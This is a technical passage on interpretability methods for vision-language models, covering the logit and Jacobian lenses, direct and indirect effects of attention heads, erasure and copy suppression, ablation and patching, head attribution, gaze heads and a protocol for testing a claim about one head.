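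Suppose the rest of the stream is $(1,2,3)$, which gives "cat" a lead of 1 over "dog". A later MLP has one neuron, whose activation is the dot product of the stream with $(1,1,-1)$, or zero if that is negative. The MLP writes this activation times $(1,0,0)$ to the stream. Without the head, the activation is zero and "cat" wins. With the head, the activation is 3, so the MLP adds $(3,0,0)$ and "dog" wins by 2. The table separates the two routes by which the head could affect the answer, ignoring the final normalisation.

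| Run | Final vector | "Dog" minus "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | $(5,3,2)$ | 2 |
| Head removed from the final sum, MLP output unchanged | $(4,2,3)$ | 2 |
| Head hidden from the MLP, but kept in the final sum | $(2,3,2)$ | −1 |
| Head removed completely | $(1,2,3)$ | −1 |

The head's direct effect is the change it makes to the logits when every later component keeps its normal output. Direct logit attribution measures only this effect, which is zero here. The indirect effect, which is 3 here, is the change that comes through components that use the head's output. The two effects add up to the total in this example, but they may not in a real model, because a neuron's response to one input depends on its other inputs.

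How much of a head's effect is direct and how much is indirect depends partly on its depth. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured the two effects separately for head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small and found that most of the head's effect on the model's loss was direct. That model has only one layer after layer 10, so few components could carry an indirect effect. The router head that Hua and colleagues found in layer 11 of Qwen2.5-VL-7B (Section 4) has more than 450 heads and MLPs after it at the same position. If removing such a head changes the answer even though its readout contains no relevant word, an indirect effect is the obvious explanation. Finding which later components carry that effect takes many more runs, since each one is a candidate.

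A test for links between components can miss them if it uses the wrong coordinates. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) examined what middle-layer components of a small text model pass to the components that read them. Decoding the writing component through the unembedding matrix and the reading component in its own layer's coordinates gave a correlation of −0.02, which suggests no connection. With both in the reading component's coordinates, the correlation was 0.28, and the links beat random ones of the same size in 76% of cases. Oskin obtains these coordinates by substituting tokens into many texts and averaging the vectors that reach the layer. The second correlation is still modest, but a researcher relying on the first would have discarded real connections.

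### The Jacobian lens

In the toy model, anyone who knew how the neuron responds could correct the readout. The Jacobian lens, which *Verbalizable Representations* introduces, makes a similar correction in real models. It replaces the later layers with their average linear effect:

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^L_{t'}}{\partial x^l_t}\right], \qquad \text{JLens}(x^l_t) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\,x^l_t)\big).$$

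The derivative measures how a small change to the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$ changes the final stream at position $t'$. The average covers 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text, every position $t$ in them, and every $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the ordinary logit lens.

While the toy neuron is active, its Jacobian turns the head's output $(1,1,-1)$ into $(4,1,-1)$. The logits become 3 for "dog", 0 for "cat" and −3 for "tree", so the indirect effect is visible. But the lens uses an average over prompts, so "dog" scores 1.5 if the neuron is active in half of them and 0.03 if it is active in one out of a hundred. The lens therefore shows a vector's average effect across prompts, which may differ from its effect in the run under study.

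The best evidence for the lens comes from swapping one word's direction for another's. On the prompt about webs, "spider" appeared in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer matching the new word in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

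In a second test, the researchers took concept directions they had built without the lens and split each into a part made up of at most 25 Jacobian-lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically had only 10% to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the concept's lens directions at their normal values. The lens thus captures a small part of the vector that strongly influences this kind of reasoning.

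*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) compared the logit lens and the Jacobian lens on Gemma 3 4B, an open VLM, using only text prompts. The two lenses' directions for the same word were almost perpendicular at layer 8 of 34, with a cosine of 0.06, but the cosine rose to 0.79 at layer 33. To make the model output a chosen word, the researchers added that word's direction at the last token. The logit-lens direction worked for at least 90% of items from layers 6 to 8, while the Jacobian-lens direction did so only from layers 22 to 30. The Jacobian lens worked better for changing what the model reasoned from. When the researchers swapped one country for another at the country's own token, the model gave the new country's capital in 73% of pairs with the Jacobian lens and 2% with the logit lens at the same layer.

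These results suggest using the plain lens for words a head promotes in the answer, and the Jacobian lens for content that later positions will use, including the content of image tokens. Averaging over later positions may also suit image tokens, since the token directly after a patch is of little interest.

*Verbalizable Representations* searched the model's weights for heads whose OV matrices amplify the lens's directions and copy each one faithfully, then disabled the top 1%. In the most affected layers, 67% of the 25 highest-ranked words remained in the readout, compared with 86% after disabling random heads from the same layers. The model's next word changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads. These heads seem mainly to carry content that later layers use, so a direct readout would understate their role.

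A head adds its output to the stream between the attention block and the MLP of its layer, whereas $J_l$ starts from the stream after the complete layer. Applying $J_l$ to this output would therefore leave out the response of that layer's MLP. Starting one layer earlier would include the response of that layer's heads, which don't receive this output. A Jacobian computed from the point between the two blocks matches exactly.

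There is much less evidence on images. One illustration in *Verbalizable Representations* shows Sonnet 4.5 recognising an image of a face, but a single example can't show how reliable the readout is. Zahedi and colleagues' software loads published Jacobian lenses for every size of Gemma 3, so anyone can try them on image tokens. However, those lenses were computed from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Since image tokens differ from text tokens in the same layer (Section 5), a lens averaged over prompts with pictures would be safer.

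In roughly the first third of Claude's layers, Jacobian readouts are mostly noise. The researchers don't know whether those layers hold nothing the model could put into words or the average Jacobian is too crude that far from the output. They also can't interpret some readouts from later layers. For image tokens, noisy readouts from early layers would be weak evidence that content is missing, because the verbalization lens finds objects in Qwen3-VL's image tokens at layer 0.

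### Components that cancel each other

A later head can remove what an earlier head wrote. Direct logit attribution then credits the first head with a large contribution and the second with a large opposite one, though the pair adds almost nothing to the answer. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in a text model with four layers. They tracked a head's output $b$ through the residual stream $a$ with the projection ratio

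$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|b\|^2}.$$

A ratio of 1 means the stream still contains the whole output, and 0 means none of it is left. For head 2 in layer 0, the ratio stayed near 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention block of layer 2. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote in the opposite direction and together removed about 91% of the output in the median case.

To check that these heads were reacting to the earlier one, the researchers subtracted its output from the vectors that the six heads use to compute their values. The projection ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91. The attributions of the early head and the erasing heads were correlated at −0.70 across the model's top two predictions at many positions.

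For example, given the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicts "bottom", and direct attribution credits the early head with a substantial part of the preference for "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts. The attribution stayed the same, so the head can't have inferred "bottom" from the mention of a cupboard. Four other heads with high attributions on the same kind of prompt lost much of their apparent effect, as expected.

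Two signs of erasure are a falling projection ratio and attributions that move in opposite directions. Both can be checked using vectors saved from ordinary runs, but showing that one head causes another to erase its output takes an intervention like the one above. Adding the writer's and erasers' attributions gives a better estimate of their joint contribution, but the sum no longer describes a single head. The Jacobian lens should account for consistent erasure, since the erasing heads are part of the later layers it averages. Janiak and colleagues studied one head in one small model, so it is unknown how common erasure is in VLMs.

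Some heads lower a word's logit without erasing any particular head's output. The head that McDougall and colleagues studied in GPT-2 Small does this through copy suppression. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. The head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction. Their analysis of the weights showed that for 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose logits the head lowers most. When the researchers removed everything from the head except this mechanism, it kept 77% of its effect on the model's output.

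A list of the head's top words would miss this, because the relevant word is at the bottom. A similar head in a VLM could easily mislead a study that uses the question "Is the animal a dog or a cat?". Given a picture of a dog, the head would lower "dog" because earlier components favour that word and it appears in the question. The head's score for "dog" minus its score for "cat" would be negative, and a researcher might take this as evidence that the head had misread the picture. The knowledge heads and picture heads in Section 4 are ambiguous in the same way, since a head could get either label by lowering the competing word.

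Reading both ends of the ranking helps if one first centres the logits (Section 2). Keeping the signs when adding up contributions also helps. Oskin kept them for individual MLP neurons and attention channels in 18 text models. In the median model, the contributions against the predicted token were seven times as large as the net contribution towards it. Counting components by absolute size gave between 3,000 and 200,000 behind one prediction, while dividing by the net gave dozens. A head sums many channels, so some of this cancellation has already happened in its output, but the same problem can arise between heads.

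### Reading too much into word lists

Some word lists will look meaningful by chance (Section 3). If each list had a 1% chance of seeming relevant to a photograph, about eight of 784 would seem relevant even if no head responded to the photograph.

Such patterns are easy to find. When Lincroft and colleagues taught the logit lens to philosophy graduate students, nine of the ten who finished the exercise found signs of potentially interesting behaviour on prompts they had written themselves. One student used "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:" and saw "steward" rank highly before the final layer, but was unsure how to draw a general conclusion about the model from this. One prompt isn't enough to tell whether "steward" reflects a stereotype, the pattern of the earlier pairs or a word that this model's middle layers often produce.

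A head may also write a large constant vector whatever the picture shows. In the toy vocabulary, suppose a head's output averages $(0,3,0)$ over many photographs and is $(1,3,0)$ for a photograph of a dog. The raw logits are 1 for "dog", 3 for "cat" and 2 for "tree", so the list starts with "cat". Subtracting the average leaves $(1,0,0)$, and "dog" comes first. With raw logits, this is the same as subtracting each word's average score:

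$$u_v\cdot(o-\bar{o}) = u_v\cdot o - \overline{u_v\cdot o}.$$

Subtracting a head's average output over a set of photographs removes words that the head favours on every input, but the result depends on which photographs are in the set. If they all show dogs, the subtraction also removes "dog". The constant part may also help the model answer, for example by raising nouns when the prompt asks for one word. The readout after subtraction shows how one picture differs from the others, so finding the head's full contribution still requires the original vector.

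Shuffling the images tests whether a head's word lists match the pictures. Researchers can count how often the head's top ten words include the correct answer, then pair each list with the answer for a different picture and count again. If "dog" appears in 60% of the lists for dog photographs and 55% of those for other photographs, the head produces "dog" largely regardless of the picture, which accounts for only five of the 60 percentage points. The test needs no further runs of the model, but each list must be paired with an answer from a different category, or many lists for dog photographs will be paired with "dog" again. Keeping the question fixed also helps, because differences in wording then can't produce the match.

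A shuffle doesn't protect against labels that researchers choose after seeing the lists. Someone who reads "grass", "collar" and "ball" may call the head a dog head, but "garden head" or "toy head" would fit as well. A stricter procedure is to write the label using half of the images, then ask a judge who doesn't know which head is which to match labels to lists from the other half. The judge should also get lists from random heads in the same layers. If convincing labels fit those lists just as often, the labels carry little information. The extra judging takes time, and a small set of random heads gives only a rough estimate of chance (Section 3).

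### Concepts without a token

A readout can only list tokens in the model's vocabulary. In the Claude study, the idea of a prompt injection (hidden instructions placed in a model's input) appeared as two separate tokens, "prompt" and "injection", and the reader had to put them together. Relations are even harder to read. If a vector decodes to "dog", "sofa" and "left", the reader can't tell which object is on the left. The researchers consider this missing structure a general limit of the Jacobian lens, and it applies equally to the logit lens.

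Numbers have tokens, but a model can use a count without representing it in a form the lens can read. *Verbalizable Representations* tested this with passages broken into lines of roughly equal length. When Claude continued such a passage, it broke the next line at about the right place, which requires some record of how many characters the line contains. No numbers appeared in the Jacobian readout, and swapping the directions for counts in the forties with those for counts in the sixties did not change where the line broke.

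When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and number tokens appeared at twenty positions in the prompt. This time, the same swap changed the answer to "65". Results were similar across 11 passages. The model seems to put a count into words only when the question requires one.

If the image comes before the question, the image tokens can't change in response to the question (Section 1). If the model puts a count of objects in the image into words only when asked, the logit lens would not show that count at the image tokens. It could first appear at the question or the answer position.

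Ordinary words can be unreadable too. Zahedi and colleagues replaced one word with another at that word's token in Gemma 3 4B, either by changing the vector along the Jacobian lens's directions or by copying in the whole vector from a prompt that contained the new word. The table shows how often the model then gave the answer that fits the new word.

| Task | Jacobian-lens exchange | Random edit of the same size | Complete vector copied |
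|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 73% | 0% | 99% |
| Product to company | 45% | 1% | 95% |
| Word to antonym | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 1% | 0% | 88% |

The vector for an antonym prompt such as "undue" evidently contains the word, because copying it usually works. Yet at layer 4 the lens ranked such words only about 200th at their own tokens. Words with more dictionary meanings tended to rank worse. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the averaging in $J_l$, which keeps only a word's consistent effects. A name such as "France" has much the same effect everywhere, but the effect of "flat", which has 24 meanings in WordNet, varies.

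For a concept with no usable token, researchers can train a classifier on the vectors or copy whole vectors between runs. A classifier needs labelled examples and may find information that the model ignores. Copying shows whether the vector affects the answer, but it also transfers everything else in the vector, so the two pictures should differ only in the relation or count being studied. *Verbalizable Representations* also proposes ways to build Jacobian-lens directions for phrases and expects others to improve them.

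### Readable information that the model does not use

Researchers who know these problems still use the logit lens because it needs no training and takes one matrix multiplication per vector. The Claude researchers found it quite useful in practice and say it recovers much of what the Jacobian lens does, though less reliably in early layers. It gives a reasonable first look at which words' scores a late head raises or lowers at the answer position, where most of the head's effect may be direct. For early heads and heads at other positions, a list without relevant words is very weak evidence that the head is unimportant.

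The more sceptical view is that even a clear and correct readout reveals little about what the model computes. In one experiment, Claude read a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the Jacobian readout about equally often whatever the task was. The researchers then swapped "Spanish" for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model now named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Of these two tasks, only naming the author depended on the word in the readout.

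A word can also be readable at two token positions when the model uses it at only one. Zahedi and colleagues gave Gemma 3 4B questions such as "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and "Texas" was readable both at "Dallas" and at the answer position. Exchanging the state or country at the city's token could redirect the answer in 92% to 98% of cases. Edits at the answer position showed that the model was not using the state or country there. The readout at that position still looks like a model working out the answer in two steps, because "Texas" appears in the layers just before "Austin".

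## Testing a reading by intervention

When LLaVA-1.5-7B names the dog in a photograph, the readout of head 5 in layer 20 starts with "dog" and "dogs". To find out whether the answer depends on this head's output, researchers have to change that output and run the rest of the model. They do this in several ways, which can give different results for the same head because each tests something different.

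| Intervention | What changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | The head's output becomes zero | What happens if the head adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The head's output, or its input from the image, becomes an average over other examples | Does the answer depend on what the head writes for this picture in particular? |
| Attention knockout | The head can no longer attend to chosen positions | Does the information travel along this route? |
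| Activation patching | A vector from another run replaces the original | Does this vector carry what differs between the two runs? |
| Rescaling | A constant multiplies the head's output or attention weights | How does the answer change as the head's influence grows or shrinks? |

### How interventions disturb the model

Zero and mean ablation can give opposite signs for a head's effect. The head from Section 7 has an average output of $(0,3,0)$ over many photographs and an output of $(1,3,0)$ for a dog. In the toy vocabulary, the lead of "dog" over "cat" is the first entry minus the second, ignoring normalisation. If everything else in the stream adds up to $(3,-1,1)$, the lead is 2 with the head intact, 4 after zero ablation and 1 after mean ablation. Zero ablation makes the head appear to lower the lead because it also removes the constant part of the output, which favours "cat". Mean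 ablation keeps that part and shows that the head's response to this photograph adds 1 to the lead.

The later layers of a real model have always received that constant part, so zero ablation can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the dog. Kim and colleagues avoid this with mean ablation. They replace a head's keys and values at the image tokens with averages from 100 COCO images and recompute its attention, which leaves the head's access to the text intact. But an average over many photographs may not resemble the vector from any one of them. The result also depends on which photographs are averaged, as it does when one subtracts a head's average output (Section 7).

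Attention knockout sets the scores for the blocked positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which increases the remaining weights so that they still sum to one. If a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the image and 0.4 to the text, blocking the image makes every text weight 2.5 times as large. The intervention therefore removes the image's contribution to the head's output and also amplifies the text's contribution.

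In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) designed a milder version for text-only models. They let heads at the last token attend only to that token and the first one. In the six models they tested, these two positions already receive 64% to 80% of the last token's attention on average, so the restriction changes less than it appears to. They used this restriction to study mistakes such as "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Restricting every head from a given layer onwards raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on negated statements from 50.5% to 67.8% at the best starting layer, compared with 53.6% for the logit lens at its best layer.

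The lens leaves out every later head and MLP (Section 7), so it can also be used as an intervention. The milder restriction keeps the later MLPs, which may explain why it performs better. Both figures are somewhat inflated because Zhou and colleagues report results from the layer that did best on the same prompts. In a VLM, the same restriction at the answer position would cut off the question as well as the image, so a test of visual information would have to keep attention to the text.

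Rescaling by a factor near zero is almost the same as zero ablation. *Investigating The Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* describes multiplying heads' values by a small number such as 0.001. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, suppressing a random 10% of heads this way had little effect, but performance fell sharply when the share exceeded 25%. Suppressing the 10% of heads most associated with inference left 1.3% of inference answers correct, compared with 85.3% when random heads were suppressed. After such a large drop, one needs to check that the model can still write sensible answers to other questions. Negative factors and factors well above 1, such as the sign flips in Section 3 and the attention changes in Section 4, can produce vectors that no image would produce.

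Activation patching uses only vectors that the model has produced, but combines them in a way that no real input does. If one head's output comes from a photograph of a cat and all the others come from a photograph of a dog, later layers receive a mixture they may never have processed before.

### What a patched vector carries

Patching can also show what kind of information a vector holds, if the runs are chosen carefully. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of four panels, each containing a shape with a letter inside it, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They then copied vectors from a source run into a target run that had the shapes in another order, different letters and a question about a different shape.

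Suppose the source question is about a heart in panel 3 and the target question is about a star in panel 1. If the copied vector has no effect, the model gives the target's letter from panel 1. If the vector carries the finished answer, the model gives the source's letter. If it carries a location, the model gives the target's letter from panel 3. If it carries only the request for a heart, the model gives the letter inside the target's heart, whichever panel it is in. Another outcome shows that the vector carries the arrangement of the source's shapes.

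The researchers first copied the whole residual stream at the answer position from the source to the target, one layer at a time. Copying at layers up to 20 of 36 left the target's answer unchanged in at least 99.6% of cases. Between layers 23 and 29, the model gave the letter at the source's location in the target's picture. From layer 30 onwards, it gave the source's letter in at least 95% of cases.

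The claim discussed in Section 4, that LLaVA-1.5 "knew the answer at layer 24", lacked this kind of test. For Qwen3-VL-8B on this task, the vector at layer 24 determines which letter the model will give, but it encodes a location in the picture, not the letter. A classifier trained to predict the answer from that vector might do well on one fixed picture, where each location has only one letter, and so wrongly suggest that the vector encodes the letter.

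### Why removing one head can change so little

Cutting a single head of LLaVA-1.5-7B off from the image usually changes the answer's logit very little (Section 1). Kim and colleagues found this using mean ablation on 200 COCO photographs whose main object the model had named correctly.

When removing one head barely changes the answer, the simplest explanation is that the answer is the sum of many small contributions. Another is that two heads supply the same information to a later MLP, and either head alone is enough. Other components may also change what they write once a head is removed, which is called self-repair. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies of self-repair in language models and suggest that it makes single-head ablation unreliable.

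Copy suppression (Section 7) is one possible cause of self-repair. Suppose head A adds 3 to the lead of "dog" and a later head removes two thirds of whatever A adds, so together they add 1. Without A, the later head has nothing to remove, so the lead falls by only 1 even though A's direct contribution was 3.

To look for self-repair, one can compare the direct logit attributions of all other components before and after the ablation. In this example, the later head's contribution changes from −2 to 0. If two heads merely supplied the same information to an MLP, ablating one could leave the attributions of the other head and the MLP unchanged.

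In Qwen3-VL-8B, Gandikota and colleagues found 32 heads that read the letter from the picture at the answer position. Blocking these heads' attention to the image left 88.2% of answers unchanged, because the text tokens between the name of the shape and the answer position had also read the letter and provided a second route. When the researchers blocked both routes, only 2.6% of answers were unchanged. The small effect of blocking the heads alone therefore doesn't show that they hardly matter.

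In the reverse test, the researchers blocked the image from every head at every text position, with two exceptions. All heads could access the image at the name of the shape, and the 32 heads could also access it at the answer position. The model still gave the right letter in 95.1% of cases, compared with 4.8% when 32 random heads had access at the answer position instead. The 32 heads are therefore sufficient to read the letter but not necessary.

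The importance of a route can also change with the prompt. In the same study, 16 other heads carried the location from the name of the shape to the answer position. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading the text, the model kept 7.8% of its answers on questions with one answer. On questions with several matching panels, it kept 66.8% of its first answers, because it could also work out the location at the answer position.

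### Estimating the contributions of all heads together

To deal with heads that can replace one another, Kim and colleagues ablate many at once and estimate each head's contribution by regression. They call this head attribution. For each photograph, they cut off a random 75% of the heads from the image, record the logit of the answer, and repeat this 10,000 times with a new random selection. They then fit

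$$\hat{\pi}(x) = x^\top\theta + b,$$

where $x$ has a 1 for every intact head and a 0 for every ablated one, $\hat{\pi}(x)$ is the predicted logit on the scale of Section 2, where the intact model scores 1, and $\theta$ holds one coefficient per head. They fit the model to 80% of the runs, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small, and test it on the rest. One photograph takes about 0.8 GPU hours with LLaVA-1.5-7B, so 200 photographs take about 160.

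A case with two heads shows why the share of ablated heads matters. Suppose the logit is 1 if either head is intact and 0 if both are ablated. Ablating one head alone doesn't change the logit. If each head is ablated independently in 75% of runs, each affects the logit only in the 75% of runs where the other is ablated, so the regression gives both a coefficient of 0.75. If each were ablated in only 12.5% of runs, the coefficients would be 0.125. Consistent with this, Kim and colleagues found that the method worked better when they ablated more than half the heads.

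Conversely, the regression in head attribution may underrate heads that work only as a pair, for example when one passes information to the other. If the logit is 1 only when both heads are intact, removing either destroys the answer, but each head's coefficient is just 0.25.

Across ten models from the LLaVA, InternVL2.5 and Qwen2-VL families, the regression explained 77% to 92% of the variance in held-out runs, and the correlation between predicted and actual logits ranged from 0.88 to 0.96. A fit this good doesn't prove that heads contribute independently. In the example where either head is enough, a linear model explains 86% of the variance even though the two effects aren't additive. The fit also describes a model with three quarters of its heads cut off from the image, and the same heads could matter less when all the others are working.

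Kim and colleagues therefore tested the ranking itself. Faithfulness is the logit when only the top-ranked heads are intact, and completeness is the logit when only those heads are ablated. With a good ranking, a few heads should be enough to bring faithfulness above 0.8 and completeness below 0.2. Head attribution reached these thresholds with fewer heads than a random order, a ranking by attention to the image or a ranking by single-head ablation. It also had more data, since it used 10,000 runs per photograph, about ten times as many as single-head ablation takes for LLaVA-1.5-7B's 1,024 heads.

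Completeness required many more heads than faithfulness. In the example where either head is enough, one head gives perfect faithfulness, but completeness requires removing both. A gap between the two numbers therefore suggests redundancy. The gap grew with model size, and Kim and colleagues conclude that larger models have more redundant heads. Part of the growth could be because those models have more heads overall.

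The most important heads were generally in the middle to late layers. Some mattered for most photographs and others for only a few. Photographs of the same or related objects tended to have similar coefficients, and this was also true across real photographs, sketches and clip art. When Kim and colleagues reworded the question in nine ways, the new coefficients had an average cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.97 with the original ones.

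Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation between how much a head attended to the image and how important the head was. Early heads in the LLaVA models often attended strongly to the image without contributing much. Attention was a better predictor of which image tokens mattered, however. Across the tokens of an image, its correlation with token importance was 0.70 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

Their results also bear on where to take a readout. Image information entered the text mainly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which LLaVA-1.5 splits into five tokens ending in the colon. Keeping only the most important heads and letting them attend to the image at just three of those tokens preserved 97.7% of the logit those heads had produced. The colon, the answer position, had the largest effect, but a head that brings in image information at an earlier token could have an uninformative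 readout at the colon.

### Do the important heads have readable outputs?

Kim and colleagues applied the logit lens to the five highest-ranked heads for photographs of a dog, a boat and a doughnut. Most of the 15 top-ten word lists fit the picture, but they did not always match the name of the object.

| Photograph | Head of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Some of its top words |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | Layer 20, head 5 | "dog", "dogs", "fetch" |
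| Dog | Layer 14, head 29 | "Nature", "Safari", "species" |
| Dog | Layer 14, head 26 | "oga", "heits", "uby" |
| Boat | Layer 17, head 18 | "boats", "ships", "vessels" |
| Doughnut | Layer 17, head 18 | "ourd", "oca", "widget" |
| Doughnut | Layer 20, head 5 | "bread", "cookies", "pie" |

For the dog, the second most important head produced mostly word fragments. Head 18 in layer 17 was readable for the boat but mostly unreadable for the doughnut, although it ranked fifth for both. No list for the doughnut contained "donut", perhaps because the tokeniser splits the word. These cases show that a head can matter for an answer without having a readable output, as one would expect if later components use that output (Section 7).

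The lists can't show how often this happens, because they come from one model and three pictures. There are also no lists from low-ranked heads in the same layers for comparison. If those heads also produced "boat" and "water" for the boat, readable words would not be evidence that a head is important. The two methods also measure different things, because a regression coefficient includes the head's indirect effects and its contribution at every text position.

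### Gaze heads

Redirecting a head's attention tests whether it can determine what the model describes. Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to whichever part of a picture the model is describing. They used comic strips with six panels, asked what was happening in each panel in turn, and scored every head by

$$\text{GazeScore} = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6} A_{k,k},$$

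where $A_{k,k}$ is the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to panel $k$ when the question is about panel $k$, averaged over 500 strips. A head scores well only if it attends strongly to the image and changes panel with the question. The 100 highest-scoring heads, out of 1,152, are mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a whole strip, their attention moved from panel to panel along with the text.

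To steer the model, the researchers added a large number to these heads' attention scores for one panel and subtracted it from the scores for the other panels. They then asked the model a question about the whole strip, and another language model judged which panel the answer described. In 3,000 trials on 500 new strips, the answer described the chosen panel 83.1% of the time.

| Heads redirected | Answers describing the chosen panel |
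|---|---|
| 100 gaze heads | 83.1% |
| 100 heads with unusually high attention to the image | 69.0% |
| 100 heads with the most concentrated attention to the image | 60.2% |
| 100 random other heads from layers 20 to 35 | 14.6% |
| All 1,152 heads | 0.9% |

Guessing would succeed 16.7% of the time. The result for all heads is lower because the model stopped producing coherent text. The choice of control matters, since random heads with gaze scores below the median reached 38.6%. Using 100 heads also worked best on these strips, so the headline figure is a little optimistic. The rate was 36% with five heads and 73% with 200. Rewording the question changed the rate by around 20 points.

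The method also worked on ordinary photographs. When Gandikota and Bau directed the gaze heads at an object in a COCO image, the model named it 76.5% of the time, compared with 25.9% for other heads. Results were weaker in other model families. The best rate was 39.0% for LLaVA-1.5-13B, 35.3% for LLaVA-NeXT-7B (where random heads reached 26.7%), and 8.3% for Bunny-3B. The researchers suggest this may be because these three models keep their image encoders frozen during training. But the models also differ in resolution and in their language models, so the comparison doesn't establish the cause.

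The intervention is severe because a very large boost to one panel should also take nearly all of the heads' attention away from the text. The boost leaves the scores for text tokens unchanged, but softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1, so more weight on the panel means less on the text. Even a boost of 10, which gave a rate of 79.8%, multiplies the panel's weight relative to the text by about 22,000. A boost of 1, which multiplies it by 2.7, gave a rate of 33.2%.

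Gandikota and colleagues used patching to find a more selective set of 32 letter-reading heads, 23 of which are among the 100 gaze heads. Copying the source run's queries into the 32 heads moved the answer to the source's panel in 74.0% of cases, compared with 64.2% for the 100 gaze heads. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that attention is a poor guide to importance, though the 32 heads had the advantage of being chosen for this task.

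Gandikota and colleagues also tested the heads' readout by intervening on the model. They asked the model in English, German, French or Chinese to name the shape of a coloured marker. The 32 heads' combined readout was nearly the same when only the language changed, and its top words were always English or Chinese. The researchers then replaced the heads' outputs with those from a run with another picture and another language. In 82.0% of cases, the model named the shape from the other picture but answered in the language of the original question. Copying the outputs of 16 different heads changed the language instead.

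### A protocol for one claim

Suppose we want to test the claim that head 5 in layer 20 of LLaVA-1.5-7B carries the object's name to the answer position. Its logit-lens list for the dog supports the claim, but its list for the doughnut contains other baked goods, so the head might carry only a broad category.

1. **Prediction.** Choose about ten objects whose names are single tokens, and collect new photographs that the model names correctly. Before any intervention, check by shuffling the images (Section 7) that the head's readout favours the right name. Then write down the predictions in the table below.
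2. **Intervention.** Run the model on a photograph of a dog and replace the head's output at the answer position with its output for another photograph. Let all later components respond. If they stayed fixed, the result would follow almost entirely from the two readouts and would add nothing to them.
3. **Control words.** Record the centred logits of "dog", of the name of the object in the other photograph, and of a name that fits neither, such as "horse". Include words for the scene, such as "grass", to check whether the head carries the background.
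4. **Control heads.** Repeat the patch with each of the other 95 heads in layers 19 to 21. If two of them shift the logits as much as head 5 does, the p-value is $3/96$, or 0.03. With 100 pairs of photographs, this takes 9,600 patched runs, slightly fewer than head attribution needs for one photograph.

| Replacement comes from | If the head carries the name | If it carries only "animal" |
|---|---|---|
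| Another dog | Little change | Little change |
| A cat | "dog" falls and "cat" rises | Little change |
| A boat | "dog" falls and "boat" rises | "dog", "cat" and "horse" fall together |

The test should measure logits rather than count changed answers, because a single head will rarely change the answer by itself. For the same reason, a null result needs a second test. This test can cut off a random 75% of the other heads from the image, as Kim and colleagues do, and repeat the patch many times with different selections. The control heads need the same treatment.

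The claim is wrong if the patch from the cat photograph has no more effect than the control patches in either condition. It is also wrong if "dog" changes only when the replacement comes from a non-animal image, or if "horse" rises as much as "cat". If the predicted shift appears only when most other heads are cut off, the head can carry the name, but the model doesn't normally depend on that head for it.
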